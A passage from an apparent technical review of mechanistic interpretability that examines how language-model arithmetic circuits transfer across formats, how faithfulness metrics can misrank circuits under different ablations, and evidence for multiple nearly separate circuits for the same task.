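| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading predicted success at least as well as either probe in every language, and it remained significant with the other predictors included. But the probes were trained on 2,000 labelled problems in digits and had to transfer to words. A probe trained on labelled English problems might do considerably better.

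Entropy is the stronger alternative to loading. It predicted about as well as loading in English and much better in Spanish and Italian. It also needs no labels and only one run of the model, whereas loading requires a reference circuit, two forward passes and a backward pass. Entropy is the better first choice for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust. Loading could still be useful in combination with entropy, and it connects the failure to something inside the model.

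### Testing the causal reading

Attribution patching is an approximation, so de Varda and colleagues repeated the analysis with real patching in all 13 models. They ran each sign-flipped prompt, overwrote the digit circuit's neurons with their values from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original preference returned. More returned on problems the model had answered correctly. This correlation between recovery and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and significant in 32. It was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

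This confirms that the neurons affect the answer and that the approximation did not produce the item-level result. It does not show that using the digit circuit makes an answer correct, because the patch restores whatever answer the model originally gave. Easy problems might engage the circuit more, and the model is more likely to get them right anyway. The regression did not include the number of terms or whether the problem required carrying. The study also did not measure loading on neurons for an unrelated task, which would be a stricter control than random neurons.

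A more direct test is to change the neurons in a run that fails. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* does this in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compares the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems, with the answer always a numeral. Accuracy still depends on how the problem is written. The 1-billion-parameter model solves 21% of multiplications written as symbols but 73% of those written as code.

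The researchers ranked neurons with attribution patching, re-ranked the best candidates with real patching, and kept those that were important in all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they looked only at layers 16 onwards. Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replacing the rest with their averages preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance. Both tests left attention and all earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

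The repair experiment worked as follows:

1. Find a calculation that the model gets right in one format and wrong in another.
2. Record the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the successful run.
3. Copy them into the failed run and see whether the answer is now right.

Copying about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems to symbolic problems fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons fixed almost none.

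The paper concludes that failures mostly come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. But the repair may simply copy the finished answer into the failed run. A linear probe can already read the answer from the residual stream at layer 19 in more than half of cases, and many of the copied neurons are in later layers. In that case, the repair would show that the model can use the same output neurons in either format, but the failed run could still have reached its wrong answer through a different circuit.

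### Shared neurons and shared algorithms

The same study also tested whether the shared neurons do the same job in each format. It builds on the idea that language models calculate with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, and another when dividing the result by some number leaves a particular remainder. Together, many such neurons make the right answer more likely.

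A neuron can have several of these roles. Between any two formats, a shared neuron's roles had an average IoU of 0.75. But only 30.6% of shared neurons had exactly the same roles in all three formats, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Shared neurons' functions are clearly related across formats but usually not identical, so counting the neurons that two circuits share overstates how similar the calculations are.

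De Varda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They measure which neurons two formats engage but do not identify the procedure those neurons carry out. Li and Subramani make the same point about circuit overlap in general.

### Separate circuits for arithmetic and language

If digit and word problems share a circuit, it might be a general circuit for reading structured expressions rather than one for arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this with ten tasks in five models in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* To find each task's circuit, they used the averaged-gradient form of attribution patching and kept the top 2.5% of edges. They then ran each circuit on every other task.

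Circuits for digits and English number words were largely interchangeable:

| Model | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, words | Faithfulness of digit circuit on words | Faithfulness of word circuit on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
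| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 0.36 | 0.31 |

These results also show that a circuit can transfer without making the model accurate. In Qwen3-4B, the digit circuit is almost as faithful on words as the word circuit, yet the model's accuracy falls by 32 percentage points from digits to words. Faithfulness here measures how well a circuit preserves the model's preference between two given answers, and a model can prefer the right answer to one wrong answer while ranking a third answer above both. This agrees with the asymmetry in de Varda and colleagues' results, where engaging the circuit did not guarantee success.

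To separate arithmetic from reading, Kisako and colleagues asked the models to find the structure of an expression or a sentence. In "6 + 2 * 5", the model had to name the part to calculate first. In "many students study", it had to name the main word of the smallest phrase. The circuit for each task did not transfer to the other. In Qwen3-8B, the expression circuit scored 0.57 on expressions and 0.14 on sentences, while the sentence circuit scored 0.69 on sentences and 0.18 on expressions.

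The wider separation between language and arithmetic is less symmetrical than the paper's summary suggests. In Qwen3-8B, the digit-arithmetic circuit scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on three language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. But the circuits for those tasks scored 0.23 to 0.29 on digit arithmetic, up to half of the arithmetic circuit's own 0.60.

Some of the transfer may come from scoring only the first token of each answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for naming categories ("roses, and other flowers") scored 0.41 on identifying which part of an expression to calculate first, a task with no obvious connection to naming categories. That task's own circuit scored 0.51. In Qwen3-8B, language circuits like this one scored lower on the same task when the researchers scored whole answers.

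Experiments that remove components also suggest a separation between kinds of task. Han and colleagues found that removing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. In Li and Subramani's study, addition was the only one of six tasks with strongly specialised heads and MLP layers. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

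### Stability within a single format

Even sums in digits may not all use one circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks, with one to eight digits in each number. Instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gave every edge e a score:

c(e) = average change in the performance measure when edge e is ablated

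The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their lists of scores. A model's circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of the resulting averages.

Linking subtasks with a similarity of at least 0.6 gave about five groups. For instance, one contained sums where both numbers have the same length, while others contained sums where the first or the second number is longer. Gemma-2-2B generally did better with the longer number first, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the sum stays the same.

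The number of groups depends on the threshold, from only one at 0.4 to a steep rise above about 0.58. Sun also compared the groups with accuracy after finding them, which is weaker evidence than predicting the accuracy of new subtasks. Still, the results suggest that "the digit circuit" in de Varda and colleagues' study may be an average over several related circuits.

Some subtasks call for different circuits, so a researcher who wants to predict success from stability has to know whether two subtasks ought to use the same method. Sun tested Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value should not change the answer, but the model used a different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model again used different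 circuits, but its accuracy held up.

Knowing what a component computes can make prediction more reliable. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started from tasks where researchers had already located an important variable in the model. In indirect object identification (IOI), this variable is the position of the correct name. They copied the variable's value from a new prompt into prompts that the model was known to solve, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If the answers did not, they predicted that the model would get the new prompt wrong.

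They scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. When the names in IOI prompts came from another language, their method scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests on altered prompts. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know much less about the mechanism, it scored 0.785, lower than confidence at 0.810.

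## When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Most of the evidence about which circuits transfer comes from faithfulness scores, and researchers use the same scores to choose which candidate circuit to report. Both uses assume that, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher score explains the model better. Researchers have known since 2024 that a circuit's score depends on the ablation. A study from October 2026 tests whether the worse of two circuits can also get the higher score.

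### The same circuit under different ablations

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures that seven earlier studies had used to test circuits and found that no two were the same. Some studies ablated whole nodes, while others ablated edges or paths. The studies also used different replacement values. Some ablated every token, while others spared only the tokens where the circuit was supposed to act.

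Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at particular tokens, replacing their outputs with averages, and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Scores were lower with resampled values than with averages, and lower when ablating at every token than at particular tokens. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens, so ablating edges at those tokens matches their hypothesis most closely. With that procedure, the median score was well over 100%.

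A tiny network compiled with Tracr helps explain why the choice matters. It computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The circuit works without this edge under resampling, which replaces the position information with an identical copy, but not under zero ablation, which destroys it.

An earlier comparison tested three discovery algorithms that used resampling but judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher also specifies the ablation. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever parts of the model indicate that a name should come next. Mean ablation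 supplies that information, so the circuit can leave those parts out.

### How MIB scores circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, makes scores comparable by fixing these choices for everyone. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart that supplies the replacement values. Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and the benchmark tests them on private prompts.

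MIB summarises the faithfulness f of these circuits in two ways. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance from a perfect match, and lower is better. Suppose one method's circuits score 0.9 at every size and another's score 1.5. The first has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, and the second has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. CPR ranks the second method higher because its circuits do better than the model, while CMD ranks it lower for the same reason.

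*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, and circuits found by the averaged-gradient form of attribution patching had 0.03. The best entries reached 0.02, so little room for improvement remains on that task. One of them discarded edges whose importance scores changed sign between samples of prompts.

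The best CPR on the same task was 2.43, from a method that averages the scores of four others. That method also had a CMD of 0.03. It must have produced one set of circuits to match the model and another to outperform it, because a curve whose average distance from 1 is 0.03 cannot have an average above 1.03.

Later methods have widened this gap. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its importance scores by training. By September 2026 it led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, where circuits that exactly match the model would score 1. The ranking on CMD is different. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares RelP, which changes how gradients pass back through the model, with the methods in the original benchmark. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1-8B and the second best on the other two.

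*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared its method, which learns from patching several heads at once, with the leading method's published circuits and beat them on CMD in MIB's public test data. The paper also points out that both of MIB's measures give circuits with 50–51% of the components as much weight as those with 1–2%, although almost any ranking recovers the behaviour once it includes half the model.

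They propose two further measures. "Kill" is the performance the model loses when a researcher patches the circuit and leaves everything else running. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. A circuit made of parts that every task needs can have a high kill score, but its net score will be low.

### Context distortion

During a faithfulness test, a component's input becomes

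input = (outputs of kept connections, recomputed) + (replacement values for all other connections)

The component has not changed, but it may now receive an input that never occurs in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. It explains why the IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on prompts with a second "Mary", since the ablation kept information about that repetition from reaching the circuit.

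A circuit might therefore get a high score because it happens to work well with the replacement values. To look for such cases, Geng and colleagues gave each circuit S two scores. The first is its faithfulness under ablation a on 100 validation prompts:

F_a(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output probabilities)

The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so a higher F_a is better. The second score, Q, is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. On the greater-than task, Q is instead the share of predicted years that are late enough. Q always uses resampling, whichever ablation F_a uses.

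Take two circuits of the same size, and call the one with the higher Q the better circuit B and the other the worse circuit W. The score misranks the pair if

Q(B) > Q(W) and F_a(W) > F_a(B)

F_a would misrank some circuits even without context distortion, because it compares probabilities while Q compares only the top answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but changes the answer. If the model gives "Mary" 95% and "John" 5%, a circuit that gives them 60% and 40% keeps the answer but has a divergence of 0.33.

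### Edited circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested the score separately from any method of searching for circuits. They took circuits that people had already found and replaced randomly chosen components with the same number from outside the circuit. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit, usually making 30 random versions for each edit size. Four of the circuits come from language models: IOI, greater-than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and code documentation in a four-layer model.

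Ten more come from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. *InterpBench* trained transformers to implement circuits generated with Tracr, which gives more realistic weights than compiling a program directly. Each model is still very small and has only one algorithm, so these should be easy cases. Failure on them is therefore more informative than success, which does not show that a method will work on a language model.

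The next table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that each ablation misranked in the language models. The number in brackets is the average difference in Q for those pairs, in percentage points.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Code documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
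| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the greater-than task, a researcher who chose between two circuits by their zero-ablation scores would do no better than chance. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit would predict a late enough year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

The misranking rates for resampling look low partly because many of the comparisons are easy. On IOI, changing one edge leaves average Q at 99.0%, while replacing 75% of the edges lowers it to 47.7%. Almost any score can rank two such circuits correctly. Among circuits with only one edit, resampling misranked 26% of pairs on IOI and 11–17% on the other three tasks.

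But the losses in close comparisons are small. Under resampling, the median loss across all the edited language-model circuits was 1 percentage point. Each of the 100 test prompts gets replacement values from three other prompts, so a loss of 1 point on IOI is three answers out of 300. Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, the median loss was 14 points, and 10,607 of the 16,234 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more.

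### Circuits from four discovery methods

Researchers rarely choose between randomly damaged circuits, so Geng and colleagues repeated the test on circuits from four automated methods. These were attribution patching, its averaged-gradient form, ACDC (which removes edges one by one using real patching) and a learned mask. Each method ran 30 times on every task with different random seeds, and every circuit had the same size as the known one. On the four language-model tasks, the misranking rates and average losses between circuits from the same method were:

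| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Averaged gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are higher than for all the edited circuits together but similar to those for circuits with one edit. One would expect this if a method's circuits are mostly similar in quality. The median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300 on IOI, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. With 100 test prompts, some of these small differences in Q could easily reverse on a new sample.

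A small advantage in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another, but under resampling the wrong choice usually does little harm. Changing the formula for the score does not help much. Scores based on logit difference misranked 16.4% of the discovered pairs and those based on probability difference misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. All three scores can also rank the worse circuit higher for the same pair.

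### Restoring the context

Geng and colleagues next tested whether the replacement values caused the wrong rankings. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits, half from language models and half from InterpBench. The difference in Q had to be at least 0.5 points, and the worse circuit had to get the higher faithfulness score on both the validation prompts and the test prompts. For each pair, they did the following:

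1. Record the intact model's signals on each prompt.
2. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
3. Choose 80% of these groups at random, and give their connections the intact model's signals in place of the ablated ones.
4. Check whether the better circuit now has the higher score on the validation prompts. Try ten random choices.
5. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within a successful set where there is one.
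6. Test every successful choice on the separate test prompts.

At least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically one receiving component and 17 connections. The circuits stayed the same throughout, so these rankings depend on the signals the researchers supply from outside.

The 96% doesn't estimate how many misrankings context distortion causes, because the researchers selected persistent cases and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. If a random restoration reversed a ranking only one time in ten, 50 independent attempts would find at least one reversal more than 99% of the time. Restoring every outside signal would make both circuits match the model exactly, so restoring 80% of the groups may leave only small differences between them, which could favour either circuit.

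The study has no control for this. One could run the same search on pairs that the score already ranks correctly and count how often the search makes the ranking wrong. If that happened nearly as often as the search corrects wrong rankings, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, but not that restoring the context tends to correct them. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

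The selected differences in behaviour are also often small. They average 3.36 points, but four pairs of acronym circuits account for almost half of the total, and more than 40 of the 100 pairs differ by less than 1 point.

### Testing the yardstick

All these results count the circuit with the higher Q as better. But Q measures behaviour on new prompts while resampling everything outside the circuit, so the circuit's components still receive altered inputs. When F_a also uses resampling, the two scores differ only in the prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. Misranking under resampling therefore means that two behavioural tests disagree, and neither measures the circuit's behaviour with its normal inputs.

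The high rates under zero ablation can also be interpreted another way, because Miller and colleagues found that zero ablation and resampling can require different circuits. If a researcher wants the circuit to include the parts that supply constant background information, zero ablation is the appropriate test, and a measure based on resampling may favour the wrong circuit.

The models with known circuits provide evidence that zero ablation can fail badly, and this evidence does not depend entirely on Q. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of the known circuit's edges in 30 ways. The damaged circuits gave the model's answer only 11% of the time on average, yet all 30 scored higher than the known circuit under zero ablation, while none did under resampling.

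Q does not prove that a method has recovered the mechanism. In another of the same models, the known circuit agreed with the model on 97.8% of answers, while the circuits from averaged gradients agreed on 100%. Those circuits may have scored higher because they left out superfluous edges. Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each known component, which expanded the known circuit from 14 listed edges to 177.

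Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. High agreement on new prompts is at best a necessary condition for recovering the mechanism, and whether it is necessary depends on how much of the surrounding computation belongs to the task. The published circuit for code documentation agrees with its model on only 34% of answers under resampling. Either people missed much of the mechanism, or the circuit relies on outside signals that resampling disrupts. If a circuit kept working under several ablations, including ones chosen by an adversary, its behaviour would be harder to attribute to one lucky set of replacement values.

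## Nearly separate circuits for the same task

Ranking circuits by faithfulness makes most sense if there is one right circuit to find. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Under it, a language model performs each function with a unique or nearly unique mechanism, which has a privileged place in the network. Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on GPT-2 small by searching for sheaves, which are circuits that work with everything else set to zero. They looked for sheaves that perform the same task but share almost no edges.

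Researchers rarely state the assumption that a task has only one circuit, but they build it into benchmarks. *InterpBench* and similar collections score a method by how closely it recovers the one circuit that the designers put into each model, so a second working circuit would count as a mistake. MIB has no known correct circuits for its language models, but it rewards circuits that preserve behaviour with few edges. Chen and colleagues argue that this scoring presumes that ever smaller circuits converge on an essential core. Their claim seems too strong, since a small circuit can be useful without being the only one.

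### Penalising reused edges

Their method, overlap-aware sheaf repulsion, first runs DiscoGP, the mask-learning method used for the phoneme circuits, to find a sheaf R. It then runs the search again with an extra penalty for choosing edges in R. With σ(l_e) as DiscoGP's probability of keeping edge e, the penalties for size and for reuse are

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) · Σ_{e in E} σ(l_e)

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

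where E is the set of all edges in the graph. The full loss is

L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap(R)

The fidelity, sparsity and completeness terms come from DiscoGP. A new edge adds a penalty of λ_s, and a reused edge adds λ_s + λ_o. With λ_s = 1 and λ_o = 2, for example, the penalty for a reused edge is three times as large. The search can still reuse an edge if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

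### Two sheaves for one task

On indirect object identification (IOI), the method found two sheaves that always prefer the right name to the wrong one:

| Sheaf | Edges | Share of all edges | Accuracy | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 3.56% | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 3.97% | 100% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an IoU of 4.1%. Two sheaves from different random seeds without the overlap penalty had an IoU of 18.5%.

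The 4.1% IoU between circuits A and B is about twice what chance predicts, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Random selections of 1,158 and 1,289 edges from the graph's 32,491 would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges, for an IoU of 46 / 2,401 = 1.9%. The circuits share some 50 more edges than that, and random variation of roughly six or seven edges cannot explain the difference. The search kept these edges even though shared edges carried an extra penalty, so a few connections, mostly in the early layers, seem hard to replace. Still, 92% of A's edges are absent from B.

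The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with two separate mechanisms. With A removed, the model still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. If A and B worked independently, the model should still be able to do the task using B. Either the 96 shared edges include something that both sheaves need, or the other 30,000 or so edges interfere with B when A is missing.

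### Twenty sheaves and what they share

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search until they had 20 IOI sheaves, with an average of 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy:

| Sheaves found | Edges in all of them | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

Without the overlap penalty, 20 sheaves shared 20 edges and together covered 6,560. The researchers conclude that the sheaves do not converge on a common core.

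The ratio of intersection to union was bound to fall as sheaves were added, because a new sheaf can't enlarge the intersection or shrink the union. Random selections of edges are a better comparison. Twenty of them at this density would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, roughly twice as many as the sheaves cover.

With everything except the 11 remaining edges set to zero, the model still outputs the right name more than 90% of the time. The 20 sheaves therefore share a small set of edges that can do most of the task, although their overall overlap is only 0.15%. Overlap can be low despite a shared mechanism if each sheaf also contains hundreds of less important edges.

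### A chain of three edges

Within the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a sheaf of only three, which form a single chain:

1. from the input to the first MLP layer
2. from that layer to the input of head 10.7 that determines what the head copies
3. from head 10.7 to the output

This chain alone is right on 86.7% of IOI prompts, and its wiring suggests why. The two inputs that determine where head 10.7 attends receive only zeros, so the head cannot tell tokens apart and attends to them all equally. Wang and colleagues had identified 10.7 as a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. In the usual prompt, it would lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

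If this explanation is right, the chain solves IOI by counting names. In the intact model, however, the same head attends mainly to the correct name and makes the model less likely to predict it. Adding more repetitions of either name could test the explanation.

Chen and colleagues use the chain to argue that no component is essential. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, well below chance. This is puzzling because two of the edges involve only head 10.7, which normally works against the right answer.

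DiscoGP seems to need the chain to find an accurate sheaf for the whole IOI task. When the researchers prohibited all three edges, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy until they split the prompts by the order of the names. The split makes the task much easier. In one half the answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second, so a sheaf no longer has to detect which name occurs twice. Success on the separate halves therefore doesn't show that a sheaf can perform the whole task without the chain.

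### Other tasks, models and methods

The researchers found similar pairs of sheaves in GPT-2 small for grammar tasks and code documentation, with accuracies from 91.3% to 100% and overlaps from 5.1% to 11.0%. The sheaves differ mostly in their connections. The two IOI sheaves have a node IoU of 64%, compared with about 54% expected by chance for sets of this size.

In Pythia-160M, 20 IOI sheaves shared 39 edges out of 11,470. They averaged only 79.6% accuracy despite having more than twice as many edges as those in GPT-2 small, so they are weaker evidence that the model has several complete solutions.

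Other discovery methods also gave varying circuits. Attribution patching chose different edges when only the names in the prompts changed, though its circuits performed poorly. For ACDC, the researchers changed the arbitrary order in which it considers heads within a layer. For Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges and patches the rest, they changed the random seed. The table gives the IOI results:

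| Method | Average edges | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, resampling | 353 | 174 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | 320 | 35 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all output probabilities | 499 | 226 |

About half of an average ACDC circuit recurs in every run under resampling, compared with 14% under zero ablation. For Edge Pruning, 45% recurs when the circuit has to match the model's output over the whole vocabulary, and 11% when it only has to get the answer right. Chen and colleagues think the higher figure makes the circuits look more stable than they are, because matching the whole vocabulary requires edges that have little to do with IOI. But requiring only the right answer also gives a circuit more ways to pass, including ways the model does not use.

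### Backup heads

Earlier studies found redundancy in language models. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that do little on ordinary IOI prompts until a researcher disables the usual mover heads. Researchers use the term "hydra effect" for the wider phenomenon, in which other heads or layers compensate for a removed one. In these cases the second mechanism takes over only after damage, whereas Chen and colleagues say that all their sheaves are active when the model runs normally.

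Their experiments don't establish this. To run a sheaf alone, they set about 96% of the model's edges to zero, which is far more damage than disabling a few heads. The rest of the model fails without the sheaf's edges, which shows that those edges matter, but not that they produce the answer in the intact model the same way they do alone.

### The argument from superposition

In place of functional anisotropy, Chen and colleagues propose the distributive dense circuit hypothesis, which holds that a model contains several faithful circuits for the same task, with little overlap. They derive it from superposition and from the enormous number of possible circuits:

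1. **Components add.** Removing an edge removes one term from the sum in the residual stream.
2. **Effects on the logits add too.** Each edge e has a fixed effect J_e(x) on the logits for prompt x. A circuit's logits are then roughly a constant plus the sum of J_e(x) over its edges.
3. **Different circuits must collide.** Divide the possible logits into bins of width δ. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits fall into the same bin, and their logits differ by no more than δ. If there are enough circuits in one bin, two of them must also have low overlap.
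4. **Small differences do not change the answer.** If the top answer leads by γ and every logit moves by less than γ/2, the same answer still wins.

The additivity in step 2 is a strong assumption for circuits that omit 96% of the edges. Attribution patching makes the same kind of linear approximation for only one edge at a time, and its estimates are still rough.

The counting in step 3 also fails at realistic sizes. The proof uses one edge per head or MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. It also uses at least two bins for each logit on each prompt, so 100 prompts and only the two names' logits give at least 2^200 bins. With more bins than circuits, the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits share a bin. Even the full graph of 32,491 edges has too few circuits for that guarantee if the logits cover GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

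Step 4 requires the circuits to be close to the full model. A collision only makes them close to each other, so the proof assumes closeness to the full model separately. The main theorem also assumes that two sets of edges with low overlap and matching effects exist, so it shows what would follow from such redundancy. The claim that GPT-2 has this redundancy depends on the experiments.

### Small networks with many explanations

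Tiny networks allow a more complete test because researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the field's own criteria, which would make the explanation identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

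Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Interpreting each neuron as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. The number of circuits is a poor measure of how separate they are, because adding a connection that doesn't affect the output of one perfect circuit produces another.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a placement, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. This test leaves the rest of the network running, so the ambiguity does not come from setting everything outside a circuit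 to zero.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A language model has to fit many tasks into its weights, so it may be less ambiguous than a network with spare capacity and one simple task. However, a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

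Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They favour stricter criteria for those who want a unique explanation, which also require a causal justification for every component left out.

### What the result counts against

A sheaf shows only what a selection of edges can do by itself, like the learned masks on random weights that recognised vowels. The three-edge chain, for example, probably does not work the way the intact model does. The search for sheaves selects small sets of edges that give right answers with everything else set to zero. Finding many such sets may therefore show that this criterion is too loose, rather than that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for IOI.

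Chen and colleagues reply that their findings do not invalidate circuit discovery. They regard every sheaf as meaningful and causally relevant, but as one of many valid realisations rather than the single mechanism for the task. This is a sensible warning about published circuits, but it does not answer the objection. Answering it would require evidence that the intact model performs the different computations found in the sheaves.

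Bayat Makou and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, are more cautious about what to infer from finding different circuits. They ran ACDC three times, each on a new sample of the same kind of copying prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models they tested, circuits were about as accurate on another sample's test prompts as on their own, with the ratio between the two accuracies ranging from 0.99 to 1.02. They conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable circuits, which need not be separate mechanisms.

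That conclusion may not hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Whether two versions of a model appear to share a circuit can also depend on how researchers extract and compare the graphs (*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, 2026).

The number of alternatives may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Step 4 of the theoretical argument would suggest the opposite, because when the top answer's logit is far above the others, a circuit's logits can differ more from the model's without changing the answer.

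## Features that recur across contexts in a large model: Claude 3.5 Haiku

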